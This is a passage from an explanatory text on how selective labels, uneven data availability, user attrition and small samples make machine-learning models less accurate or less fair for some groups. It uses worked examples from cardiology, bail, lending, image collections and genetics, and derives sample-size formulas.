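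In medicine, selective labels can make a model worse than no model for the people doctors did not test. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Confirming the disease requires an invasive test, and doctors decide whom to test partly from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the disease clearly change the ECG, but others may leave it normal.

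In the referral example, suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a form of the disease that leaves no trace on the ECG. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 90 per cent of those with this hidden form, because of their symptoms or blood results, and 10 per cent of the others. As in group A, half the tested patients turn out to be ill. When the ECG is abnormal, doctors test 90 per cent of patients whatever their other symptoms. If 30 per cent of these patients have a visible form and 10 per cent the hidden one, 40 per cent of those tested are ill. In the records, illness is therefore more common among patients with normal ECGs than among those with abnormal ones. Among untested patients, however, about 1 per cent of those with normal ECGs are ill, against 40 per cent of those with abnormal ones. A model given only the ECG that learns the records perfectly will wrongly rank untested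 patients with normal ECGs as more likely to be ill than those with abnormal ones.

Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in real patients. They further trained three large ECG models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict who would need a stent or bypass. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a serious cardiac event or death within 30 days.

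The change of outcome could explain part of that fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on the ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among the untested patients, 34.3 per cent of those it ranked in the lowest tenth had a serious event, compared with 5.7 per cent of those in the highest tenth.

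In bail decisions, judges can act on information that nobody writes down. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, repeat an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who defined the selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017. A judge may notice that a defendant's family has come to court. Family support may make the defendant less likely to reoffend and may persuade the judge to release them, but it does not appear in the dataset. Released defendants can then be less likely to reoffend than detained defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

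### Residual unfairness

Selection can also undermine methods designed to make a model fair. One such method, by Hardt and colleagues, sets a separate cut-off score for each group so that every group has the same true positive rate, which they call equal opportunity. In lending, this means approving the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. But if builders choose the cut-offs using records shaped by past decisions, the model can still be unfair when it is applied to everyone, a problem Kallus and Zhou call "residual unfairness".

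Suppose a lender has 100 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, A and B, with one at every credit score from 1 to 100. In the past, it approved all of them in A but only those scoring above 50 in B, so its records contain 100 creditworthy people from A and 50 from B. The builders of a new model want it to approve 80 per cent of the creditworthy people in each group's records, so they require a score above 20 for A and above 60 for B. Among all applicants, the model will approve 80 of the 100 creditworthy people in A but only 40 of the 100 in B. Because the lender rejected B's lower-scoring applicants, the creditworthy people in B's records have higher scores on average than all creditworthy applicants in B, and the cut-off meant to be fair is too high.

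Kallus and Zhou prove a general version. Let *F_g*(*θ*) be the share of creditworthy people in group *g* who score no higher than the cut-off *θ*, which is the false negative rate. Let Δ_*g*(*θ*) be this rate in the records minus the same rate among all applicants. After the builders equalise the rates in the records, the gap in true positive rates between groups *a* and *b* among all applicants is

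Δ_*a*(*θ_a*) − Δ_*b*(*θ_b*)

In the example, Δ is 0 for A and 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points for B, so the gap is 40 points in A's favour. Rational lenders screen every group to some extent, so scores in the records will usually be too high for both groups. Unfairness remains if the distortion is larger for one group over the relevant range of cut-offs, and it harms the group that past decision-makers screened more harshly. If the distortions are equal at the chosen cut-offs, the adjustment works.

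To interpret the scores as true probabilities, Kallus and Zhou assume that the data are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded features and group, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Selection can still depend on those features and the group. This assumption favours the builders because it lets them correctly estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. Residual unfairness can still arise because an error rate also depends on how common each kind of applicant is, and those proportions are wrong in the records.

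They illustrated the effect with records of people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They trained a model to choose whom to stop and adjusted it so that, in the records, it would stop 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group. They then weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated rate stayed at 11 per cent for White people but rose to 14 per cent for Black people, 15 per cent for Black Hispanic people and 20 per cent for White Hispanic people. Nobody can check these figures directly, because the police did not search the people they did not stop. The calculation also assumes that, within each race and precinct, residents otherwise have the same features as the people police stopped. Those features include officers' reasons for suspicion, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the distortion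 than as a measure of its size.

Goel and colleagues found similar failures when they trained several fairness methods on data with missing records. They tested one method meant to equalise false positive rates on a dataset about criminal defendants, and the gap between groups was 0.2 percentage points in the training data but 6.1 in the test data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for decisions repeated over time. It describes computing a measure of disparity only among accepted people as "a flawed objective" when the measure depends on the true outcome.

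### What a large non-random sample is worth

It is tempting to think that a dataset covering a large part of the population must be nearly right. Meng derived an identity that shows how far this is from the truth:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies between people, and *ρ* is the correlation across the whole population between the selection indicator and the outcome. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero. The identity holds exactly however people entered the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

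Suppose that a database holds 100,000 records from a population of one million, so *f* is 0.1, and that *ρ* is 0.01. The middle term is √(0.9/0.1) = 3, so the error is 0.01 × 3 × *σ*, or 0.03*σ*. Meng calculates the size of a random sample that would have the same typical error:

*n*_eff ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

In this case, the 100,000 records estimate an average no more accurately than about 1,100 randomly selected ones would ((0.1/0.9) × 10,000).

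A small difference in selection is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. If 10 per cent of the million people are ill, *σ* is 0.3 and the error is 0.9 percentage points, so the illness rate in the database is 10.9 per cent. This happens if 10.9 per cent of ill people and 9.9 per cent of healthy people enter the database. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, which assumes random sampling, would run from about 10.7 to 11.1 per cent and exclude the true rate. More records from the same source would narrow the interval around the wrong number, which Meng calls the "Big Data Paradox". If the population and the database were both ten times as large, with the same *f* and *ρ*, a million records would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 1,100.

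Meng gives the example of the 2016 American presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between people's support for Donald Trump and their reporting of it. With that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The groups in the referral example have much larger correlations, about 0.62 in A and 0.35 in B. These produce errors of 40 and 26 percentage points, and because the errors differ, the comparison between the groups is wrong too. Meng's identity concerns averages, and he treats predictions about individuals as a harder problem. But a model's error rate is also an average, so the identity applies to test sets selected in the same way.

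Nobody can estimate *ρ* from the sample, because *S* equals 1 for everyone in it. Meng could calculate *ρ* for 2016 only because the election revealed the true result.

### What would allow a correction

Correcting for selection requires either information about people who are not in the data or an assumption in its place. The usual assumption is that outcomes are missing at random. It is often paired with overlap, the condition that every kind of person has some chance of entering the data. If both hold, people in the data can represent similar people outside it, and weighting methods can work.

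Whether the outcomes are missing at random depends on what information the earlier decision-maker used. Goel and colleagues show that if software decided using only recorded features, builders can learn the chance of each outcome for people with given features in a given group. They still cannot learn how common those features are among all applicants without outside information, such as the rejected applications. If a human decided using unrecorded information that also affects the outcome directly, builders cannot learn even the chance of each outcome, however many records they have. A lender can move from the first situation to the second when staff overrule its scoring model. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom the model approved but staff rejected because of a court judgment for debt, which the model does not use.

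Overlap can fail even when software makes every decision. In a lending simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, even though the most common values among all applicants fell in that range. Reweighting can't fix this because there are no records in that range to weight. The invented lender that never approved members of group B with scores of 50 or less has the same problem.

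Builders who kept the rejected applications can check overlap for recorded features, but they cannot test from the records alone whether outcomes are missing at random, because the test would need the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues could only infer that outcomes in Monedo's data were probably close to missing at random, since approvals were fully automated and a correction designed for hidden factors brought little benefit. Schubert and colleagues showed why the assumption matters when they simulated the ECG problem. The model still ranked patients the wrong way round with weights calculated from the ECG alone, but not with weights that used the true chances of testing, including the information hidden from the model.

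Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023; ICML 2025), Chen, Li and Mao study cases where decision-makers are assigned largely at random. Suppose a court assigns defendants to two judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, the strict judge releases 50, of whom 10 reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 19 reoffend. The lenient judge's 30 extra releases lead to 9 extra reoffenders, a rate of 30 per cent. If those 30 people are typical of all defendants, then 30 per cent of all defendants would reoffend if released. But they may not be typical when judges choose whom to release by risk, and Chen and colleagues consider the assumption needed for an exact answer too strong.

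Without it, random assignment still gives a range. Between 19 and 39 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants would reoffend, depending on how many of the 20 detained defendants would. For the strict judge, the range is 10 to 60. Since both judges see similar defendants, the true rate must lie between 19 and 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues train models to do well across such a range. Comparing the judges' ranges also tests the assumption that their defendants are alike, which would be false if the ranges did not overlap.

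Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, applied a related method to bail in New York City. They examined how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases almost everyone. A conventional model, trained on released defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than White defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. They used their estimates to remove this disparity from the model's inputs and to correct for the missing outcomes. The new model eliminated the gap and reduced average squared error by 12.1 per cent. The result depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient real judges.

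Several papers from 2026 also report a range where the data cannot give a single answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, published in June, obtains exact results when outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap between cases with and without recorded outcomes. When a judge may know more than the records contain, it obtains only ranges for certain measures of error. *Hidden Tails*, from November, calculates the range of severe losses compatible with the recorded outcomes, then ranks the missing outcomes by how much collecting them would narrow that range per unit of cost.

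The ranges can be too wide to be useful. In the referral example, a hospital might know that each group has 1,000 members but know nothing about those without a referral. It could then conclude only that between 9 and 91 per cent of A and between 5 and 91 per cent of B are ill.

Finding out about some of the missing people is more informative. Monedo did so by lending at random, and it lost money on bad loans. Where random decisions would be unethical, researchers may have to rely on judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a study from August 2026, is about predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It uses experts' imperfect guesses about those patients instead of ignoring them. The hospital in the referral example has the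 easier option of testing 100 randomly chosen people without a referral from each group. It would expect to find about one ill person in A and six in B, enough to suggest that its doctors were missing more illness in B.

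## Why some groups leave fewer records to collect

Uneven availability occurs when one group leaves fewer usable records than another before anyone starts collecting. Either nobody made the records, or people made them in a form that collectors do not gather, such as on paper or in a language they do not search. In the referral example, the hospital could find the untested patients in its own files and offer them a test, but sometimes there is no file.

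Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, but only 900 people in A and 300 in B have a record. If a collector takes half of all the records at random, the dataset will contain about 450 people from A and 150 from B, even though every record had the same chance of selection. Taking all the records would give the same 3-to-1 ratio. No method of sampling existing records can yield more than 300 people from B, so a collector who wants more must create new records or accept records in another form.

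Uneven availability, like selection, can also make a group's data unrepresentative. If the 300 members of B who have records are richer or sicker than the 700 who don't, the data will misrepresent B as well as include too few of its members.

### A patient who could not afford the clinic

A person who stays away from a clinic because of the cost seems to fit both descriptions. They dropped out of the data, like the loan applicant who took a better offer, but nobody made a record of them either. In practice, the distinction depends on who could fill the gap. A hospital can test a patient it already knows about but not someone who never came, so that person's absence is a problem of availability. Many cases are in between, because people who struggle to pay still see a doctor sometimes.

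Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) studied people who had trouble getting care in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*. They used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' survey answers to their electronic health records. Of 134,513 participants, 42.9 per cent reported trouble affording care in the previous year, and 34.6 per cent had delayed it. These participants were more likely than the rest to be young, female, Black or Hispanic.

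The researchers compared the illnesses people reported with those in their health records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records omitted a reported illness significantly more often when the person had delayed care or struggled to afford it. The differences were modest. Among people who said they had high blood pressure, for example, the records omitted it for 47 per cent of those with poor access to care and 41 per cent of the others. Everyone in the study had a health record, so counting patients would not have revealed the problem.

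Zink and colleagues then trained a model on the health records to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4 per cent of the new cases among people with standard access to care, 58.2 per cent among those who had trouble affording it and 57.0 per cent among those who had delayed it. Adding the illnesses that patients had reported themselves raised the figure for people who had trouble affording care to 69.4 per cent, evidently because those reports contained useful information that was missing from the health records.

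The size of the gap is less certain than the published margins of error suggest, which are under one percentage point. Only about 312 of the 52,046 people in this part of the study (0.6 per cent) developed diabetes. Even if all of them had belonged to one group, the margin for that group would have been about 5.5 points either way. The diagnoses also came from the health records, so correctly identifying someone with undiagnosed diabetes did not count as a success for the model.

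### Photographs and generated images

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 45 per cent of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States. They used web addresses and surrounding text to work out where as many pictures as possible came from. In Open Images, another public collection, they could place about 2 million of the 9 million pictures this way. More than 32 per cent of those were American, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60 per cent. The pictures they could place may not be typical of the rest. The ImageNet estimate also covers the full release of 14 million pictures, whereas the classifier they tested was trained on a later set of 1.2 million.

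To test classifiers trained on the two collections, the researchers asked paid workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of people from their own communities. The ImageNet classifier often labelled bridegrooms in these pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. The researchers also gathered web pictures from 15 countries. The Open Images classifier's confidence was consistently high for bridegrooms from the United States and Australia but varied widely for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Results for some other categories were similar across countries.

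This was early evidence that a classifier can fail where its training data are thin, but the researchers did not establish the cause, because they did not retrain the classifiers on a more even mix of countries. The test may also have understated the problem, because the workers found their pictures with web search, which relied partly on image classifiers. Pictures that classifiers could not recognise were therefore less likely to be in the test.

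Newer collections are far larger but have a similar skew. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three collections with English captions, including the English part of Re-LAION, a version of the LAION collection that developers use to train image generators. They selected pictures of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, and used a language model to infer the country from each caption. Of the pictures they could place, 48.0 per cent came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8 per cent from Africa and 1.8 per cent from South America. More than half of the captions gave no clue to the location.

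South American pictures are scarce partly because of the language of the captions. Among Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent. A collector who kept only English captions would have missed these pictures. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports a similar effect in another collection, where the countries that appeared differed between French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions. But the richest countries still had a large share in each language, so collecting in more languages would not remove the whole imbalance.

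Wealth may affect how many pictures of a country reach the web. In the English part of Re-LAION, Basu and colleagues found that the number of pictures of a country was strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but only weakly with its number of internet users (0.34) or its population (0.26). A country with many internet users may therefore still have few pictures with English captions.

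Having more pictures of a country does not guarantee more variety. Norway had more pictures than Mexico, but they were less varied, and many showed mountains, scenery and bridges. A picture whose caption names a country may also not show its people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that more captions in an older LAION collection named China than any other country, but only 23 per cent of those pictures showed a person.

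Recent tests still show large differences in accuracy between places. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models by showing them AI-generated pictures of everyday things, such as a local food, and asking which of four places each belonged to. Average accuracy was 82.2 per cent for China, 80.9 per cent for the United States, 64.7 per cent for Ethiopia and 53.3 per cent for Algeria.

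*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder skill, understanding the social meaning of a picture. In one pair of pictures, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with three fish in one and four in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. Models had to say whether each picture followed a local custom, broke one or did neither, and scored only if they got both pictures right. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3 per cent of pairs right, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. Models did worst on countries of the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya.

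Usable pictures of such customs are hard to find. The researchers searched a huge web collection for real examples but found enough for only 7.2 per cent of their test, so they had to generate the rest. But a lack of pictures does not fully explain the low scores. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raised the best score, but only to 45.3 per cent of pairs. The models therefore lacked knowledge of the customs themselves, which they could have learned from text.

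Some of the difference in model performance between rich and poor places comes from the words used in the test. A model asked to find "toilet paper" may miss what a poorer household uses instead. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes objects by their function, in this case "a means to clean oneself". In one model, this reduced the performance gap between high-income and low-income homes by 11 per cent, without new training data.

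Satellites photograph farmland in every country, but a crop-mapping model can still lack training examples from most places. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a model trained on American fields against crop maps from four regions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the training area, from 64.6 to 40.2 per cent. A score that weighted each crop equally also fell overall, but not in order of distance. Accuracy also collapsed on pictures from outside the growing season.

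Image generators can produce realistic pictures that still give a narrow view of a country. Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion v1.3, trained on LAION's English captions, for pictures of the same 20 things in particular countries. The pictures were moderately realistic but covered almost none of the variety in real photographs. This was true on every continent, so a country's small share of the training data cannot be the only cause.

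*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 160,000 pictures from four newer image generators, covering ten kinds of object in 16 countries. Dirt or gravel roads appeared behind 77 per cent of the cars in Nigeria, while 85 per cent of the American pictures had paved roads. The generators also made India, Nigeria and Colombia look poorer and more worn than the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. Some of that difference is real, but the pictures showed little of the range of wealth within any country.

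### Languages and dialects

The amount of online text in a language can be far out of proportion to its number of speakers, because people may speak one language at home but write in another for school, work or government. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that English made up 93 per cent of the words in the model's training data. Only a small minority of the world's people speak English as a first language.

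More recent models work in many more languages, but not equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a test across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with few digital resources and in those that do not use the Latin alphabet. The review attributes the models' better performance in English to training data that come mostly from Western sources. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia.

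The size of such a gap depends heavily on the test. When Tan and colleagues asked similar multiple-choice questions in English, with four options each, their models averaged 64.9 per cent for the United States and 43.8 per cent for Ethiopia. This format raises low scores, since guessing gives about 25 per cent, and a test in English does not measure how well a model would serve someone who writes in Amharic.

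A low score does not prove that training data were scarce. *EuraGovExam* (2026) tested 28 models on images of real civil-service exam papers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1 per cent on Taiwan's papers and 31.3 per cent on Japan's. Japan also had the lowest average score across all the models, below India. Japanese text is plentiful online, so scarcity is an unlikely explanation. The exams may differ in difficulty, or the models may have struggled to read the Japanese papers.

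Dialects are harder to count than languages, because a list of languages groups all kinds of English together. Collectors can also lose dialect text by accident, because they often use software to identify the language of a web page and discard pages in languages they don't want. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, list language identification among the tasks in which researchers have found more errors for minority groups. If the software does not recognise a post in African-American English as English, the collector may throw it away, so the dialect may make up a smaller share of the dataset than of what people write.

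### Medical and genetic data

Medical records can be scarce because patients do not reach a doctor, because the doctor does not make a usable record, or because the hospital does not share it. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) help to separate these causes for skin disease in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*. They combined 29 public datasets containing 1,135,082 images and compared the people in the images with the people who visit dermatologists around the world.

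| Group | Share of images | Share of the worldwide comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the two darkest of six skin types | 5.8% | 43.8% |
| Children under 18 | 3.0% | 31.2% |

Many people with dark skin evidently see dermatologists, but few usable images of them reach public datasets, so a lack of visits is not the only reason they are missing. Most of the images come from North America, Western Europe and Australia. The researchers suggest that children are underrepresented because rules on consent and privacy are stricter for them and because many large collections concentrate on skin cancer. The figures for skin type are estimates, since almost none of the images came with that information and the researchers used software to infer it.

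Collecting more images has not filled these gaps. Public datasets gained more than a million images between 2017 and 2025, but in most years the new images were hardly more novel than a random selection of the old ones. The range of diseases shown on fair skin kept growing, while the range shown on the darkest skin stayed close to zero. A training set could therefore gain many more examples of common moles on fair skin and still have none of a particular disease on dark skin.

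Genetic data have a similar imbalance, and its effect on accuracy is clearer. A polygenic score estimates a trait or disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, which researchers find by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people. Martin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Clinical Use of Current Polygenic Risk Scores May Exacerbate Health Disparities* that about 79 per cent of participants in these studies were of European descent, compared with about 16 per cent of the world's population. Across 17 traits, scores based on European data were on average about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for Europeans, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

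Part of the reason is that the variants in a score often have no effect themselves. They serve as markers because people who have them tend to have a nearby variant that does have an effect. These associations differ between populations, so a good marker in Europeans can be a poor one in West Africans. Adding more European participants would make the scores more precise for Europeans but wouldn't show which markers work in other populations.

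### When badly served users leave

A model can also cause a shortage of records if its errors drive people away and its builders retrain it on data from those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers with those accents become discouraged and stop using it, so they supply less data for the next version.

Their model of this process works in periods. In each period, some users leave and others arrive:

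*N*_next = (1 − *d*) × *N* + *b*

Each period, a group with *N* users loses a share *d* of them and gains *b* new ones. Its size stops changing when departures equal arrivals, so *d* × *N* = *b* and *N* = *b*/*d*. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups arrive every period. If 10 per cent of group A leave each period, the group settles at 100/0.1 = 1,000 users. If 20 per cent of group B leave, it settles at 100/0.2 = 500. The table shows how the groups grow if each starts with 100 users.

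| Period | Users in A | Users in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 686 | 457 | 40% |
| 20 | 891 | 495 | 36% |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |

Equal numbers of people from each group tried the service, but B ends up with a third of the records. If the builders retrain the model on these records, B's error can rise, because the model has fewer examples of B to learn from and B counts for less in the average error that training minimises. Suppose the new model drives away 25 per cent of B each period but only 8 per cent of A. The groups will settle at 400 and 1,250 users, and B's share will fall to 24 per cent. Another round of retraining could reduce it further, although B cannot disappear while 100 new people from the group arrive each period.

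The loop can start even when the model is fair at first. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model uses a single number for two groups. The ideal number is −1 for the first group and 1 for the second, and each group's error is the squared distance from its ideal. When the groups are the same size, the model's number is 0, and both groups have an error of 1. If chance raises the second group's share to 55 per cent, the number moves to 0.1, so the second group's error falls to 0.81 and the first group's rises to 1.21.

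In this example, the share of users who stay is *e*^(−error), which is 44 per cent for the second group and 30 per cent for the first. If equal numbers of new users joined each group, these rates would take the second group's share to about 56 per cent, so the small imbalance grows. The researchers prove that this happens when a gain for one group harms the other enough and users react strongly enough to errors. Otherwise, the groups can return to balance.

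They also tested the idea with software that suggests the next word as a person types. They trained versions on 366,361 tweets, with between 10 and 90 per cent in African-American English, and had 1,000 paid workers use them to copy tweets in either that dialect or standard American English. The workers then said whether they would keep using the software, and the researchers used their answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. No worker had the chance to leave a real service, and the researchers assigned the dialects regardless of how the workers normally wrote.

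The evidence from deployed systems is weaker. Hashimoto and colleagues write that researchers have observed feedback loops in predictive policing and credit markets, but the one paper they cite for both is about credit. Loops in policing would also work differently. Suresh and Guttag describe factory workers whose managers watch one site more closely, find more mistakes there and so watch it even more closely. In this example, the badly treated group leaves more records, which make it look worse.

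*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the mathematics to speaker verification and medical diagnosis, where people stay if the system classifies them correctly, and to loans and jobs, where they stay if it approves them. The paper shows how the loop could operate in those settings, but not how often it does. To detect the loop, a company would have to measure whether errors made a group's members leave and whether the next model then served that group worse. Many online services do not record which groups their users belong to, so they could lose a group this way without noticing.

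## Why random sampling does not remove the problem

Suppose that none of the faults described so far occurs. Everyone in the population has a record, and the builders choose records at random, so nobody's chance of selection depends on their group or their outcome. A model trained on this ideal sample can still work worse for a small group, for three reasons:

1. A random sample contains each group roughly in proportion to its prevalence, so a small group supplies few records.
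2. A model's error falls as it gets more relevant examples to learn from.
3. Some of what the model must learn about a group can come only from that group's own records.

If all three conditions hold, the model will tend to make more errors on the smaller group. In Suresh and Guttag's example, pregnant people form 5 per cent of the population, so a random sample of 10,000 adults contains about 500 of them. A medical model can learn a lot from the other 9,500 that also applies to pregnant patients, but not which test results are normal during pregnancy.

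In *How big data is unfair* (2014), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argued that even unbiased data would leave a problem, the "sample size disparity". He reasoned that models generally improve with more examples, so they generally do worse with fewer, and there are always proportionately fewer examples of a minority.

To show what a model might need to learn about each group, Hardt described a social network that tries to detect fake user names. Among white Americans, many people share the same short names, so an unusual name suggests a fake profile. In some other ethnic groups, names vary much more and few people share one, so an unusual name is normal. Examples from the first group would mislead a model judging names in the second.

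He also thought the disparity would be hard to correct, because anyone who found a way to get a better model out of less data would use it to improve the majority's results too. This is a good reason not to expect better algorithms to close the gap, but it does not apply to collecting more records from the minority.

### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express the argument as a formula for the average error on group *g*:

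error on *g* ≈ *σ_g*² × *n_g*^(−*p*) + *τ_g*² × *n*^(−*q*) + *δ_g*

As before, *n_g* is the number of records from the group and *n* is the number from all groups together, here counted in the training data. The first term is the error from having too few of the group's own records. The constant *σ_g*² sets its size, and the exponent *p* sets how quickly it shrinks as those records accumulate. If *p* is 0.5, for example, *n_g*^(−*p*) is 1 divided by the square root of *n_g*. The second term is the error from having too few records overall, and it shrinks as the dataset grows, whichever group the new records come from. The last term, *δ_g*, is the error that remains however much data the builders collect.

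The formula is an approximation, and the researchers apply it only to groups with a minimum number of records. It also assumes that records from one group never worsen results for another, but in one dataset of skin images, the researchers found that leaving out the largest study slightly improved results on the others.

For one simple model, they derived a formula of this kind mathematically. Suppose that a model predicts blood pressure from ten features, such as age and weight. Each feature has the same effect in groups A and B, but blood pressure in one group is higher by a fixed amount. Each group therefore has its own baseline, or intercept, *c_g*:

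*y* = *β* · *x* + *c_g* + noise

Here *x* is the list of a person's features and *β* is the list of their effects. If the noise has variance *σ*² and there are *d* features, fitting this model by the standard method of least squares gives an average squared error on new members of group *g* of about

*σ*² × (1 + 1/*n_g* + *d*/*n*)

The 1 is the noise, which no model can predict. The 1/*n_g* comes from estimating the baseline from the group's own records, because an average of *n_g* noisy measurements has a variance of *σ*²/*n_g*. The *d*/*n* comes from estimating the effects of the features from everyone's records.

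With *σ*² = 1 and 1,000 people, of whom 50 belong to B, the error is about 1.030 for B and 1.011 for A, a difference of less than 2 per cent. The gap would be larger if every feature had a different effect in each group and the builders fitted the groups separately. They would then have to estimate 11 numbers from each group's records, which would add at least 11/50, or 0.22, to B's error but only about 0.012 to A's. The harm from a small sample therefore depends on how much the model has to learn separately about the group.

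The general formula also shows what happens when builders enlarge a random sample. Suppose a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, and *σ_g*² is 1 and *p* is 0.5 for both groups. The table gives the first term for each group.

| Records in the sample | Minority's records | Minority's first term | Majority's first term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 4.4 |
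| 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 4.4 |

Collecting four times as much data halves both terms. The minority's term falls by more, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.034 to 0.017. But the ratio of the two terms stays the same, because the minority still supplies one record in twenty. A random sample would need 190,000 records, 9,500 of them from the minority, to bring the minority's term down to the majority's original 0.010. The builders could get the same reduction by adding 9,000 minority records to their first sample.

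The ratio of the groups' total errors can still change as the sample grows. If both groups also have an error floor of 0.10 and the second term is negligible, the minority's total error is 31 per cent higher than the majority's with 10,000 records and 16 per cent higher with 40,000.

### Groups that are missing by chance

A small random sample may not include anyone from a rare group. If a group's prevalence is *γ*, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes none of its members is (1 − *γ*)^*n*. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the population and the sample has 200 people, this chance is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, and the chance of including exactly one member is 27 per cent. With 300 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 5 per cent.

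The risk of missing a group is greater when builders care about many small groups, such as combinations of race, sex and age. In a population with ten separate groups of 1 per cent each, at least one of those groups will be absent from about 77 per cent of random samples of 200 people.

A group of 30 people can easily include nobody with a particular disease, and so can a group of several hundred. If a complication affects one adult in 500, whether or not they are pregnant, and one adult in 20 is pregnant, a random sample of 10,000 adults will contain about 19 cases among people who are not pregnant. About 37 per cent of such samples will contain no cases among the roughly 500 pregnant people.

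Builders who know each person's group can draw a fixed number of people from every group so that none is missing. But if those numbers are proportional to each group's share of the population, small groups will still have few records.

### The mix that minimises total error

Rolf and colleagues show that a proportional sample is often not the best choice, even for a builder who cares only about results for the population as a whole. The builder therefore often can't justify worse results for a small group by saying that proportional sampling is best overall.

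The population's total error is the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's prevalence *γ_g*. Suppose that the builders can afford *n* records and must choose each group's allocation, *α_g*, so that *n_g* = *α_g* × *n*. If *p* is the same for every group, the choice affects only the first term of the formula, so they need to minimise the sum over all groups of

*γ_g* × *σ_g*² × *α_g*^(−*p*)

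while the allocations add up to 1. At the best mix, swapping a record from one group for a record from another cannot reduce the total, so one more record from any group must lower the total by the same amount. In mathematical terms, the following quantity must equal the same constant, *λ*, for every group:

*p* × *γ_g* × *σ_g*² × *α_g*^(−(*p*+1)) = *λ*

Solving for *α_g* shows that the best allocation is proportional to (*γ_g* × *σ_g*²)^(1/(*p*+1)). It does not depend on the size of the dataset.

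If the groups have equal constants and *p* is 1, each group's allocation is proportional to the square root of its prevalence. If the minority is 10 per cent of the population, the square roots for the minority and majority are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority should make up 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25 per cent, of the data. The table compares three mixes of 1,000 records, with *σ_g*² = 1 and only the first term counted.

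| Minority's share of the data | Minority's error | Majority's error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 25% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

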